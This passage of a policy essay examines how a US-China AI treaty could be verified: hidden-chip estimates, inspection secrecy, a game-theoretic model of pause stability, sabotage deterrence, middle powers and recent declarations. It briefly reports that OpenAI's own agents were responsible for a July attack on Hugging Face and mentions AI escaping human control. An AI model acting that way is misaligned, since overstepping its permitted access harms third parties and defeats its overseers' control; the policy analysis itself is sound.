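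They also thought in August 2025 that it was not obvious existing models could do much to bring superintelligence closer, so inspectors could concentrate on training. That was reasonable at the time, but Amodei's later proposal to make companies wait before using a new model to improve its successors suggests that it may not stay true for long. Once finished models can do much of the research, inspectors have to watch what people use them for, and nobody knows how well that would work.

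Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, point out that nuclear inspectors can rely on physical measurements. Under the INF Treaty, for example, they could tell a banned missile from a permitted one by the neutrons it gave off. No comparable measurement can show that an AI system will cause harm. This is a good reason for a treaty to limit chips and computing operations, which inspectors might be able to count, even though these quantities are a crude guide to danger.

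### Could a country hide a secret project?

How much a violator could do in secret depends on how many chips it could hide. The table shows Scher and colleagues' estimates of what governments could find, alongside the time each hidden site would need, assuming its H100 chips run at half their top speed.

| Hidden H100 chips | Could governments find them? | Time for 10^24 operations | Time for 10^26 operations |
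|---:|---|---:|---:|
| 16 | Difficult | 2 years | 200 years |
| 100 | Probably difficult | 117 days | 32 years |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 12 days | 3.2 years |
| 10,000 | Probably | 28 hours | 117 days |
| 100,000 | Yes | 3 hours | 12 days |

A government that hid 1,000 chips could break the draft's limit in less than two weeks. It would gain little, because the resulting model would probably be weaker than models anyone can already download. A run of 10^26 operations would be more worrying, but it would take so long on 1,000 chips that someone might well notice. The danger would be greater if the government also discovered better training methods.

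Secret research is even harder to detect than secret chips, although a large project would leave clues. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are essential. Inspectors could interview these people and track where they work. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western scientists had stopped publishing about nuclear fission and warned Stalin that they were probably working on a bomb. A similar silence from well-known AI researchers would be suspicious. But five unknown researchers working on a new method would probably escape notice unless one of them reported it. To encourage such reports, member countries would offer whistleblowers and their families asylum.

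A country that suspected a secret site could request an inspection, and the host would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours. Each country could receive up to 20 of these inspections a year. However, the draft's Executive Council would have to approve every one by consensus, and its only members at first would be the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention is much stricter, because it takes a three-quarters vote to block an inspection. The obvious fix is to give each country a fixed number of inspections a year that the other can't refuse, as New START did at declared bases.

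### What would an inspection give away?

Data centres raise the same conflict between openness and security that Coe and Vaynman found in earlier arms control. An inspector who checked a training run thoroughly could learn how the company trains its models, see customers' private data or secret military work, and find out how to steal the weights. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that inspectors may find it easy to confirm that a site can prevent chip theft, but harder to confirm the much stronger security that weights need.

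Satellites can already see large data centres, so their locations are less of a secret. But moving chips into fewer places would make them easier to attack. Scher and colleagues count this as an advantage because the threat of attack would deter cheating, though the Chinese army may disagree.

The draft has some protections. Inspectors would examine code and data under supervision and couldn't take storage devices away. Sensitive sites, such as those of intelligence agencies, could rely more on automatic monitoring and less on visits by foreigners.

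But the treaty's technical body would also have to give the United States and China everything it learned. Officials from each country could therefore learn a good deal about the methods of the other country's companies. This might be tolerable under a limit of 10^24 operations, because the models would be behind the frontier and could use only approved methods. If a treaty allowed runs of 10^27 operations, the same rule would expose the most valuable secrets in the industry.

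A safer arrangement would give foreign governments only a yes-or-no answer. The company could load its records into a sealed computer at the data centre. The computer would repeat part of the training run, compare the fingerprints and report whether they matched. New START followed the same principle by letting hosts cover their warheads before inspectors counted them. Both governments would need to trust the computer, and each would suspect a machine the other had built. They could order many identical copies and let each side choose some at random to take apart.

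In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), Mauricio Baker concluded that with enough preparation, including affordable ways to check chips without exposing secrets, checking an AI treaty might be no harder than what nuclear inspectors had already managed. He was writing about AI that needs thousands of specialised chips, so his conclusion would not hold if people learned to train dangerous models on ordinary computers.

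### How would an agreement start, and how would it end?

Scher and colleagues admit that governments are not yet willing to adopt their treaty, so they describe one way to build up to it:

1. The United States and China issue a joint declaration, promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and begin tracking chips.
2. They set up secure channels between officials, exchange confidential yearly reports on their most important systems and data centres, and give notice of large training runs.
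3. They negotiate limits and test the inspections.
4. The full agreement takes effect.
5. Governments use the time to work out how to develop superintelligence safely.

The early steps would cost little and would be useful even if the later ones never happened. Baker likewise favoured building an incomplete inspection system early, so that governments could expand it quickly once they wanted to. But leaders might stop after the second step, while the number of chips they would eventually have to find keeps growing.

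If a country broke the finished agreement, the others would normally begin with sanctions. As a last resort, the draft would let any member sabotage, seize or bomb the equipment, and the other members would promise in advance not to retaliate. That might work against a small country, but neither China nor the United States is likely to keep such a promise after foreign missiles have hit one of its data centres. If either cheated, the other would more plausibly respond by restarting its own AI development.

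In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, proposed a later pause, called Plan A. Under the plan, as described in *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), the United States and China would agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence. They would pause in 2035, once AI had reached the level of the best human experts, and restart in 2040. During the pause, each country would declare its compute and make its research transparent. Inspectors would count chips and audit data centres, and all training would take place in audited clusters.

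Plan A would let people benefit from much better AI before the pause, and give engineers years to develop inspection equipment. But AI as good as the best experts could do AI research itself, so inspectors would have to check what existing models were doing as well as whether anyone was training new ones. Scher and colleagues want to stop early to avoid this problem.

A treaty should also specify when its limits will be relaxed. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) reviewed treaties on weapons and the environment and found that none had a test for deciding that its purpose was complete. A fixed end date is easy to check, but companies could prepare in advance to race once it arrived. Governments could instead relax the limits after a period without serious AI incidents, but someone who wanted to keep the limits could stage an incident. An expert judgement that AI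 had become safe enough would be a more direct test, although governments might disagree with it.

Finke therefore recommends limits that last five years at first. In that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing them, covering AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and damage to society. If the member governments couldn't agree on the conditions, they could extend the limits by two years or end them. The five-year term is sensible because researchers should know more by then, but the option to end the limits gives a government that wants to race a reason to reject every proposal.

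The two plans differ most over leaving early. Finke would let a country withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. His main worry is a country outside the treaty that suddenly acquires enough chips to compete. The fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, so members could leave in time to stay ahead. The November 2025 draft would require a year's notice, and the departing country would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters. That would protect everyone else much better, but a government might refuse to join a treaty it could leave only by giving up its AI industry.

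### Why might a pause become harder to keep?

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, modeled how long two rivals would be willing to keep a pause going. In his main example, a leader and a follower both stop improving their AI when the follower is six months behind. The catch-up time is how long the follower would need to reach the leader's frozen level if it secretly resumed work at full speed.

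The catch-up time starts at 12 months. This is longer than the six-month lag because the follower initially gets 81% of its progress from the leader's ideas and has less to learn from them as it gets closer. But both sides keep adding chips during the pause, so a secret project that started later would move faster. If compute doubles every six months and quadrupling it doubles the pace of research, as Gan assumes, the catch-up time falls to 8.61 months after a year and 5.74 months after two, even though neither country's AI has improved.

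The response window is the catch-up time minus the time the leader needs to restart its own work, which the main example sets at zero. Each outcome also has a value for each country, on an arbitrary scale:

- 2.5 if both pause, before paying for inspections;
- 1.0 if both race;
- 3.2 for a country that cheats without a response from the other;
- 0.6 for a country that stays paused while the other cheats.

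If the leader catches the follower cheating in time, the leader restarts and both end up in a race, which is worth 1.0 to the follower. If it doesn't, cheating is worth 3.2. At a 32% chance of being caught, cheating is worth about 2.5 on average, the same as keeping the agreement, so any higher chance should deter the follower.

Monitoring intensity, m, is the average number of times a month that inspectors would find proof of cheating while it was going on. If the response window is w months, the chance that they find proof in time is

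1 − e^(−mw)

For this to reach 32%, m (findings per month) times w (the window in months) must be at least 0.383. With a 12-month window, m must be at least 0.0319, or about one finding every 31 months. A shorter window requires a higher m.

Monitoring at level m lowers each country's payoff by 27m. Pausing together raises that payoff by 1.5 compared with racing, so neither country will accept a monitoring level above 1.5/27, or 0.0556. The response window therefore has to be at least 0.383/0.0556, or 6.89 months.

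| Month of the pause | Response window, months | Monitoring needed, m | Value of pausing after monitoring costs | Better than racing (1.0)? |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.64 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.30 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.04 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.70 | No |

The window shrinks to 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, enough monitoring to deter cheating costs more than the pause is worth. If monitoring cost half as much, a window of 3.45 months would be enough, and cooperation would hold through month 31.8. The example ends there because the planned pause lasts 36 months, which leaves a cheater too little time to catch up. If monitoring cost twice as much, the window would have to be 13.79 months, but it starts at only 12, so the two countries would never agree to pause.

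These dates depend on assumptions and are not forecasts. The six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time are the AI Futures Project's judgements. Gan chose the values of the outcomes, the cost of monitoring and the growth rate of compute. He also assumed that the follower would always have 12 months to respond if the leader cheated. If that window shrinks too, cooperation may end at month 12.4. If the leader needs one month to restart, cooperation ends at month 14.8. A follower with as much compute as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months, so the two would never agree at the baseline monitoring cost.

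The model also assumes the follower wins once it passes the leader's frozen level. But in Gan's example, a leader that waited out the full 36 months would still be first to build AI better than the best experts. Cheating is much less tempting if reaching that level first is all that matters.

Inspections can deter a rival from cheating even if they would usually fail to catch it. If the follower cheated anyway, it would still have a 68% chance of succeeding. Reducing that to 10% at the start of the pause would take about six times as much monitoring, and each country would lose 5.2 as a result, far more than the 1.5 it gains by pausing.

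The threat to restart must also be believable. In Gan's simulations, the chance of catastrophe is 80% if both countries race from the beginning. If governments believed that figure, the leading country would rather stay paused than respond to cheating by racing, so its threat would deter nobody. After 6.1 months of safety research, a race would be safe enough for the threat to work, but cooperation would then last only until month 10.4.

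The model may be too pessimistic because it assumes the follower can run its whole programme in secret. If inspectors were in every large data centre, the follower would have to rely on hidden chips, which would slow it down and give the leader longer to respond.

The two countries could also stop adding chips, since growing compute shortens the window. The November 2025 draft would let its Executive Council limit how many AI chips factories make each year. Nvidia would oppose that, but something like it may be necessary for a pause as long as Plan A's five years, because on Gan's main assumptions cooperation would break down less than a third of the way through. Doing the same safety research on both sides, and verifying it, would help less, extending cooperation to month 25.5.

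### Is it easier among allies?

Democracies that shared control of AI would have better ways to check on each other. A joint regulator could require companies to hand over records, question employees under oath and take disputes to court. British and American engineers could work at the same data centre every day, and would learn more about what was happening there than they would from occasional visits. If the partners owned the model together, they could also examine its weights.

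Allies would also have less to fear from a mistake. If France secretly trained a model above an agreed limit, Germany would be angry but probably not in danger. In terms of Gan's model, allies would gain less from cheating and monitoring would cost less, so an agreement could last longer.

Allies still keep secrets from each other. American companies compete with European ones, and a French inspector at Anthropic might learn something useful to a French company. The United States might also hide a military project from the inspectors. Its allies would have little power to force an inspection, though they might hear about the project from someone who worked on it.

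Friendly governments could start by testing verification equipment on each other, but that would not satisfy a rival. Washington and Moscow agreed in 1974 to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but the treaty took effect only in 1990, partly because they disagreed about how to measure the explosions. In 1988, each let the other's scientists bring instruments to its test site to measure a nuclear explosion. American and Chinese engineers could do something similar by retraining an old AI model, whose secrets no longer matter, in front of each other. Each side could try to hide a forbidden training run so that they could find out which methods detect it.

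## Which countries would have to take part, and will they?

Inspectors can check only the countries that let them in, so an AI agreement would achieve little if countries with much of the world's AI computing capacity stayed out. Nicolas Miailhe, who brings governments and AI companies together for safety talks, writes in *AI race needs a brake pedal* (The Korea Times) that the United States has about 75% of that capacity, China 15% and the European Union 5%. On those figures, a treaty between the United States and China alone would cover 90%. A treaty among all countries except China would cover 85%, one among all except the United States 25%, and one without either of them 10%.

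Supporters of an agreement disagree about where to begin. Some want democracies to secure a lead together and then bargain from it. Others think any limit on superintelligence must include China from the start. Still others think middle powers should act first and then draw in the United States and China.

### Should democracies get ahead first?

Amodei argued in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that democracies should lead in powerful AI. A coalition of democracies would secure its chip supply, build powerful AI quickly and keep advanced chips from its adversaries. It would then threaten them with its military superiority and offer them a share of AI's benefits to persuade them to stop competing. The democracies could begin at once, without having to trust the Chinese government.

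NATO tried something similar in 1979, when it decided to put new missiles in Europe and also offered to negotiate limits on them. The Soviet Union walked out of the talks when the missiles began to arrive in 1983, but it came back in 1985 and signed the INF Treaty in 1987. Gorbachev's rise to power probably mattered at least as much as the missiles.

There is also evidence against bargaining from a lead. Stalin turned down the American plan of 1946 when only the United States had the bomb. Export controls on chips haven't made Beijing more willing to accept American terms either. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China was ordering few of the Nvidia chips it could still buy because it was trying to make its own (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). He thought China was probably "many years behind" in chips,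 but the best Chinese models seem to be only months behind. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that China is close enough to believe it can catch up. While it believes that, it has reason to hurry and little incentive to make concessions.

The strategy also has no natural stopping point, because somebody could always argue that the coalition would get better terms by waiting another six months, however far ahead it already was.

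### Does China have to join from the start?

A limit that left China out would restrain only the countries that accepted it. Abecassis and colleagues estimate that the United States had computing power equivalent to about 1.08 million H100 chips in October 2025. Miailhe's percentages would then give China the equivalent of about 216,000. At half their top speed, these could complete a training run of 10^27 operations, the limit in Forethought's plan, in about eight weeks. Both figures are rough. Competing companies own the Chinese chips, but the government could make those companies work together if it thought the benefit was large enough.

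China is also more likely to keep rules it helped to write. When Amodei called for slower AI development in September, a Chinese government spokesperson dismissed the idea as unfair and an attempt to hold back Chinese competition, according to WBJB's *Trump and Xi strike cordial tone at summit amid underlying tensions* (2026).

China might find it easier than the United States to carry out an agreement. In November 2020, Chinese regulators stopped the payments company Ant from listing its shares two days before trading was due to begin. An American president would need legal authority to halt a training run at Anthropic.

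Democracies need China's consent for only some measures. Testing models before release, guarding their weights and reporting incidents would all make people safer even if China did none of them. The main objection to waiting for China's consent is that democracies could spend years doing nothing. A low limit on training does need that consent, because without it the members would fall behind while China trained the models they had given up.

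### Can middle powers go first?

Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, a call for research proposals, argues that middle powers such as Britain, France, the Netherlands, Canada, Japan, South Korea and Singapore can contribute parts of the chip supply chain, independent testers and neutral inspectors. Some have already had an influence. Britain set up the first AI Safety Institute, which other governments copied, and Singapore brought American and Chinese researchers together to agree on priorities for safety research.

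Miailhe sees a model in the treaties that protect the ozone layer. In 1985 governments signed the Vienna Convention, which gave them common definitions and a forum for comparing data but set no limits on ozone-destroying chemicals. Seven weeks later, scientists published their discovery of the ozone hole, and in 1987 governments agreed on binding limits in the Montreal Protocol. Members also restricted trade in the chemicals with non-members, and in 1990 they created a fund to help poorer members with the costs. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

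The early members did draw in a reluctant China, but they included the United States, then the largest producer of the chemicals. The 1997 ban on anti-personnel landmines is a better test of what middle powers can do alone. Canada and Norway led the negotiations and more than 160 countries joined, but the United States, China and Russia did not. Even so, the United States hardly used such mines for decades, perhaps because the treaty had made them disreputable. Finland, Poland and the Baltic states left the treaty after Russia invaded Ukraine, because they feared they would be next.

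The table shows what supporters of each approach could expect if one of the two leading countries refused to join.

| Approach | If China stays out | If the United States stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Democracies get ahead first | The lead lasts, and China later accepts terms it now rejects | There is no lead to bargain with |
| China joins from the start | China catches up, and the members drop their limits | American companies race ahead, and China refuses to be bound |
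| Middle powers act first | Chinese companies accept tests to sell abroad but train as they like at home | American companies accept tests to keep their customers, but Washington may retaliate |

The last prediction has the most support so far, because OpenAI and Anthropic have made safety promises to foreign governments that their own government hasn't joined. However, the companies gave up little by making those promises, and they would lose a great deal under a foreign limit on training.

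### Could threats of sabotage replace a treaty?

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang think rivals could restrain each other without a formal agreement. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), they argue that a great power would sabotage a rival's AI project rather than let the rival get superintelligence first, because the rival could then dominate it. If each side expects this, neither has much reason to rush to build superintelligence. They call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, in which each superpower could destroy the other even after being hit first.

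The sabotage could begin quietly, with spies or hackers who spoil a training run. If that failed, a government could openly attack the data centre's computers or power supply, and eventually bomb it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want governments to make clear in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and reveal enough about them to prevent an attack by mistake. One great advantage of MAIM over a treaty is that it doesn't need China's signature or a vote in Congress.

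The threat of sabotage deters a government only if it believes its rival would carry it out. Suppose a country would lose 60 units if its rival got superintelligence first and 300 in a war. Even if sabotage were sure to work, it would be worthwhile only if the chance of it starting a war were below 20%. A government that saw AI as an ordinary technology might put the first loss at 6, and the limit would then be 2%. President Trump has called superintelligence "almost completely good", so Beijing might doubt that he would risk a war to stop a Chinese project.

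It would also be hard to know when to attack. Under mutual assured destruction, a government retaliates after missiles have been launched, but under MAIM it would have to strike first, based on a forecast of what a rival's computers will soon be able to do. The decisive advance might also be a new algorithm, which spies could miss.

Sabotage usually only delays a programme, and it can make the target more determined. After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Iraq expanded its nuclear weapons programme and hid it better. Great powers have also been reluctant to attack each other's programmes. In 1963 and 1964, American officials considered destroying China's nuclear sites, but President Johnson decided against it, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964. China now has hundreds of nuclear weapons, so an attack would be far more dangerous today.

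Other countries would share the danger without having any say. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) shows a model of a data centre in Abu Dhabi for Stargate, an American-led project. A government that wanted to cripple American AI might bomb the United Arab Emirates before Texas.

Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in an essay of 22 November that it was "hard to imagine" humanity keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than people, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. MAIM might deter a government from building such a system on purpose, but it could do little about a company that built one without realising it. The threat MAIM describes may already exist between the United States and China. Inspections would make that threat less dangerous, because each side would be less likely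 to attack over a false alarm.

### What have governments agreed to?

On 21 September, the leaders of Norway and Finland launched a joint statement that called on companies to accept independent evaluation and mandatory testing before release. It also asked governments to share reports of serious incidents, and UN members to explore a new institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring countries together when AI passed certain thresholds. According to *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), leaders or foreign ministers from 20 countries signed it, along with the president of the European Commission.

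The statement's signatories included Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign, according to The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the statement, but it doesn't create an institution or define the thresholds, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* noted. It also contains no request to slow down.

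Britain, France and Japan joined the Paris declaration of 9 November. The other governments that signed are Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone, according to Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). Companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and France's Mistral AI also signed. The US and Chinese governments did not sign, and neither did Google or Meta, BetaKit noted.

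The Paris signatories promised to develop common methods of evaluating frontier models, publish non-sensitive results in a standard format, and warn each other about serious incidents. Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers. Developers promised to have ways of shutting down models under their control, "including during training and internal use", though each company would decide for itself when to use them. By covering training, this commitment goes further than most American proposals, which wouldn't apply to a model until its training was over.

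The declaration also commits its signatories to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities establish or recognise. The United States has few binding standards for frontier AI, so the commitment adds little to what Anthropic and OpenAI already have to do. The version the Dutch government published a day after the one in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) adds "verification" to the list of urgent priorities, but neither version explains who would verify what. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he objected to nothing in the text, but that "it will never work" without regulators to follow it up.

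The United States and China have made their own arrangements. After Xi visited Washington in September, the White House announced a channel for reporting incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Bessent said on 10 November that the two countries would also share testing methods, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

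Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that before a warning channel could work, each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, then agree with the other on how serious an incident must be to require a warning. An AI agent breaking into computers in the other country would probably qualify. The July attack on Hugging Face would have been a good test of the channel, but the US government could not have warned Beijing until OpenAI had worked out that its own agents were responsible.

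Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they had agreed that AI should never carry out major military actions without human involvement, but no written statement from the talks included this. Three days before the meeting, the Commerce Department had tightened the limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. The two governments seem able to discuss accidents while they compete, as American and Soviet leaders did.

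None of these texts is legally binding. Trump has also made clear that he doesn't want them to lead to anything stronger. Before the September summit he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", and in Shenzhen he rejected "any form of globalist regulation". On the same trip he told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted regulations, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. It's hard to know what he meant, but his administration has proposed no binding limit on frontier training.

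### What could middle powers withhold?

Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) reasonably argues that no middle power can match the United States or China on its own, but that together they can keep some freedom of choice. Several are trying to build up their own AI industries. The Canadian government, for example, has announced a $1.6 billion investment in the AI company Cohere. That is less than 0.2% of Anthropic's compute commitments. The investment also gives the government a financial interest in a company it may have to regulate.

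Their control of chip-making equipment is stronger. ASML is the only company that makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines used to print the most advanced chips. The German company Zeiss makes the mirrors for those machines, and Japanese companies dominate the market for the light-sensitive chemicals. South Korean companies make most of the fast memory that AI chips need.

Using this power against the United States would be difficult. ASML gets the light sources for its machines from a factory in San Diego, so Washington could stop production too. Taiwan's factories would also keep the machines they already have. A Dutch embargo would probably hurt Taiwanese and South Korean chipmakers first, and the coalition would want them on its side.

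An embargo also encourages its target to find other suppliers. In 2019 Japan restricted exports of three chip-making materials to South Korea during a dispute over wartime forced labour. South Korean factories kept running, and the government spent heavily on domestic suppliers. Middle powers could probably cut off chip-making equipment only once, so they should save that threat for something as serious as a refusal to stop a dangerous training run.

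Middle powers can more easily use conditions on access to their markets, because they can start with mild ones. Their technical skill may also give them influence without a confrontation. The network of national AI safety institutes, which Miailhe says Britain now manages, could write the tests that American and Chinese officials will need for their own talks. The United States and China may each prefer a test from Britain or Singapore to one from the other.

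### Would a club of democracies be legitimate?

A group of democracies doesn't need anyone's permission to restrain its own companies, since this would mostly make outsiders safer. Its claim to legitimacy would be weaker if it built dangerous AI itself, or denied chips to countries that had no part in its decisions. People in countries outside the group, such as Nigeria, would then bear some of the risk and lose some of the benefit without a vote.

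Anthony Ohemeng-Boamah, who writes about development in Africa, argues in *The case for United Nations leadership on AI* (Mail & Guardian) that the UN should have a larger role. Most countries in Africa and the wider Global South use frontier models but don't make them. They may still suffer more than their share of fraud, cyberattacks and lost jobs, and many lack the regulators to deal with these. He argues that rivals who don't trust each other's laboratories could still agree at the UN on common tests, rules for reporting incidents and thresholds for stronger safeguards. He also wants money for regulators in poorer countries and a formal voice for countries without frontier companies.

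Joint control wouldn't require a world regulator. In 2024, a UN advisory body proposed seven less ambitious measures, including a scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue and a global fund. The General Assembly created the panel and the dialogue in August 2025. When it voted on the panel's members in February 2026, only the United States and one other country voted against them.

A decision made through the UN isn't necessarily democratic. Iceland has the same vote in the General Assembly as India, which has more than 3,000 times as many people. Many member governments never won a fair election. The Security Council can make binding decisions, but the United States and China can each veto them. The UN's advantage is that every country has a seat, so a rule that passes there is harder to dismiss as a Western plot.

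Countries outside the club can also turn to China. At a conference in Shanghai in July, China announced AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South, according to Asia Times. A club that offered these countries nothing could push them towards Chinese models and chips. The club would do better to publish its conditions for joining, accept any country that met them, and give poorer countries a say in how it shared AI's benefits.

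The coalition now forming includes countries that aren't democracies. Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political rights, classes Bahrain, Kazakhstan, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates as "not free", and all four signed the September statement. Their membership does little harm in a group that tests models and reports accidents. It would matter much more if members shared model weights, which a dictator could use to watch or control his people.

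A club limited to democracies would have to decide what to do when a member stopped being democratic. NATO has no procedure for expelling a member. Portugal was a dictatorship when it helped found the alliance in 1949, and Greece remained a member under the colonels who seized power in 1967. The European Union can suspend a member's voting rights, but only after all the other governments agree that it is seriously and persistently violating the EU's values. When the EU began proceedings against Poland and Hungary, each promised to protect the other, and neither lost its vote. Withholding EU money worked better because it didn't require unanimity.

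An AI club should let two-thirds of the other members vote to suspend a member government. It could also automatically cut off a suspended member's access to new models and chips. These measures would not be much use against the United States if it held most of the data centres. The other members would have to get their own copies of the model weights and their own compute before American democracy was in doubt, because they would be unlikely to get them afterwards.

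### What could change in 2027?

The Democrats who take over Congress in January will have at least 250 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate, according to Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast. If they all voted together, they would need the following numbers of Republicans:

| Aim | Republicans needed in the Senate | Republicans needed in the House |
|---|---:|---:|
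| End a Senate filibuster and pass a bill | 4 | 0 |
| Override a presidential veto | 11 | 40 |
| Approve a treaty | 11 | No vote |

Wiblin thinks an AI bill could probably get sixty Senate votes, but that overriding a veto would be very hard without weakening the bill. Congress could still attach measures to laws that a president can hardly veto, such as the annual defence bill. Wiblin suggests using such a law to fund the federal office that would probably regulate AI. Committees could also question company staff under oath about what models they are training, and allies would learn a good deal from the answers. But Congress can't negotiate a treaty, so unless Trump changes his mind, the United States is unlikely to join one before his term ends in January 2029.

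Britain holds the presidency of the G20 in 2027. The group includes the United States, China, India, the EU and the African Union, so it covers nearly all of the world's AI compute. As president, Britain sets the agenda and can invite guests such as Singapore, but the members normally act by consensus and can't pass laws. But they adopted a declaration in Johannesburg in November 2025 even though the United States boycotted the meeting. Britain could seek agreement on what counts as a serious AI incident, a definition the United States and China need for their warning channel anyway.

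The next summit in the series that Britain began at Bletchley Park in 2023 is due in Geneva in 2027. The United States and China both signed the Bletchley declaration, which was not binding. At the Paris summit in February 2025, China signed a declaration that the United States and Britain refused to sign. Switzerland could invite Chinese companies to make the same promises that OpenAI and Anthropic made this November, starting with the promise of a way to shut down a model during training.

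A crisis could change more than any of these meetings. Chatham House (2026) argues that rivalry makes global coordination on AI nearly impossible for now, so governments should plan what they would do after an AI disaster. Wiblin likewise expects that only another shock, at least as great as the Hugging Face attack, could change Trump's mind or produce a majority able to override him. That attack led to two declarations and a promised warning channel, but no binding limits.

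Governments have moved faster after a disaster when they already had a text to work from. In January 1985, the International Atomic Energy Agency published voluntary guidelines on when countries should tell their neighbours about a nuclear accident. The Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, and the Soviet Union said nothing publicly for two days. Negotiators used the guidelines to draft a binding treaty on early warning, which governments adopted that September. The Soviet Union and the United States both signed it.
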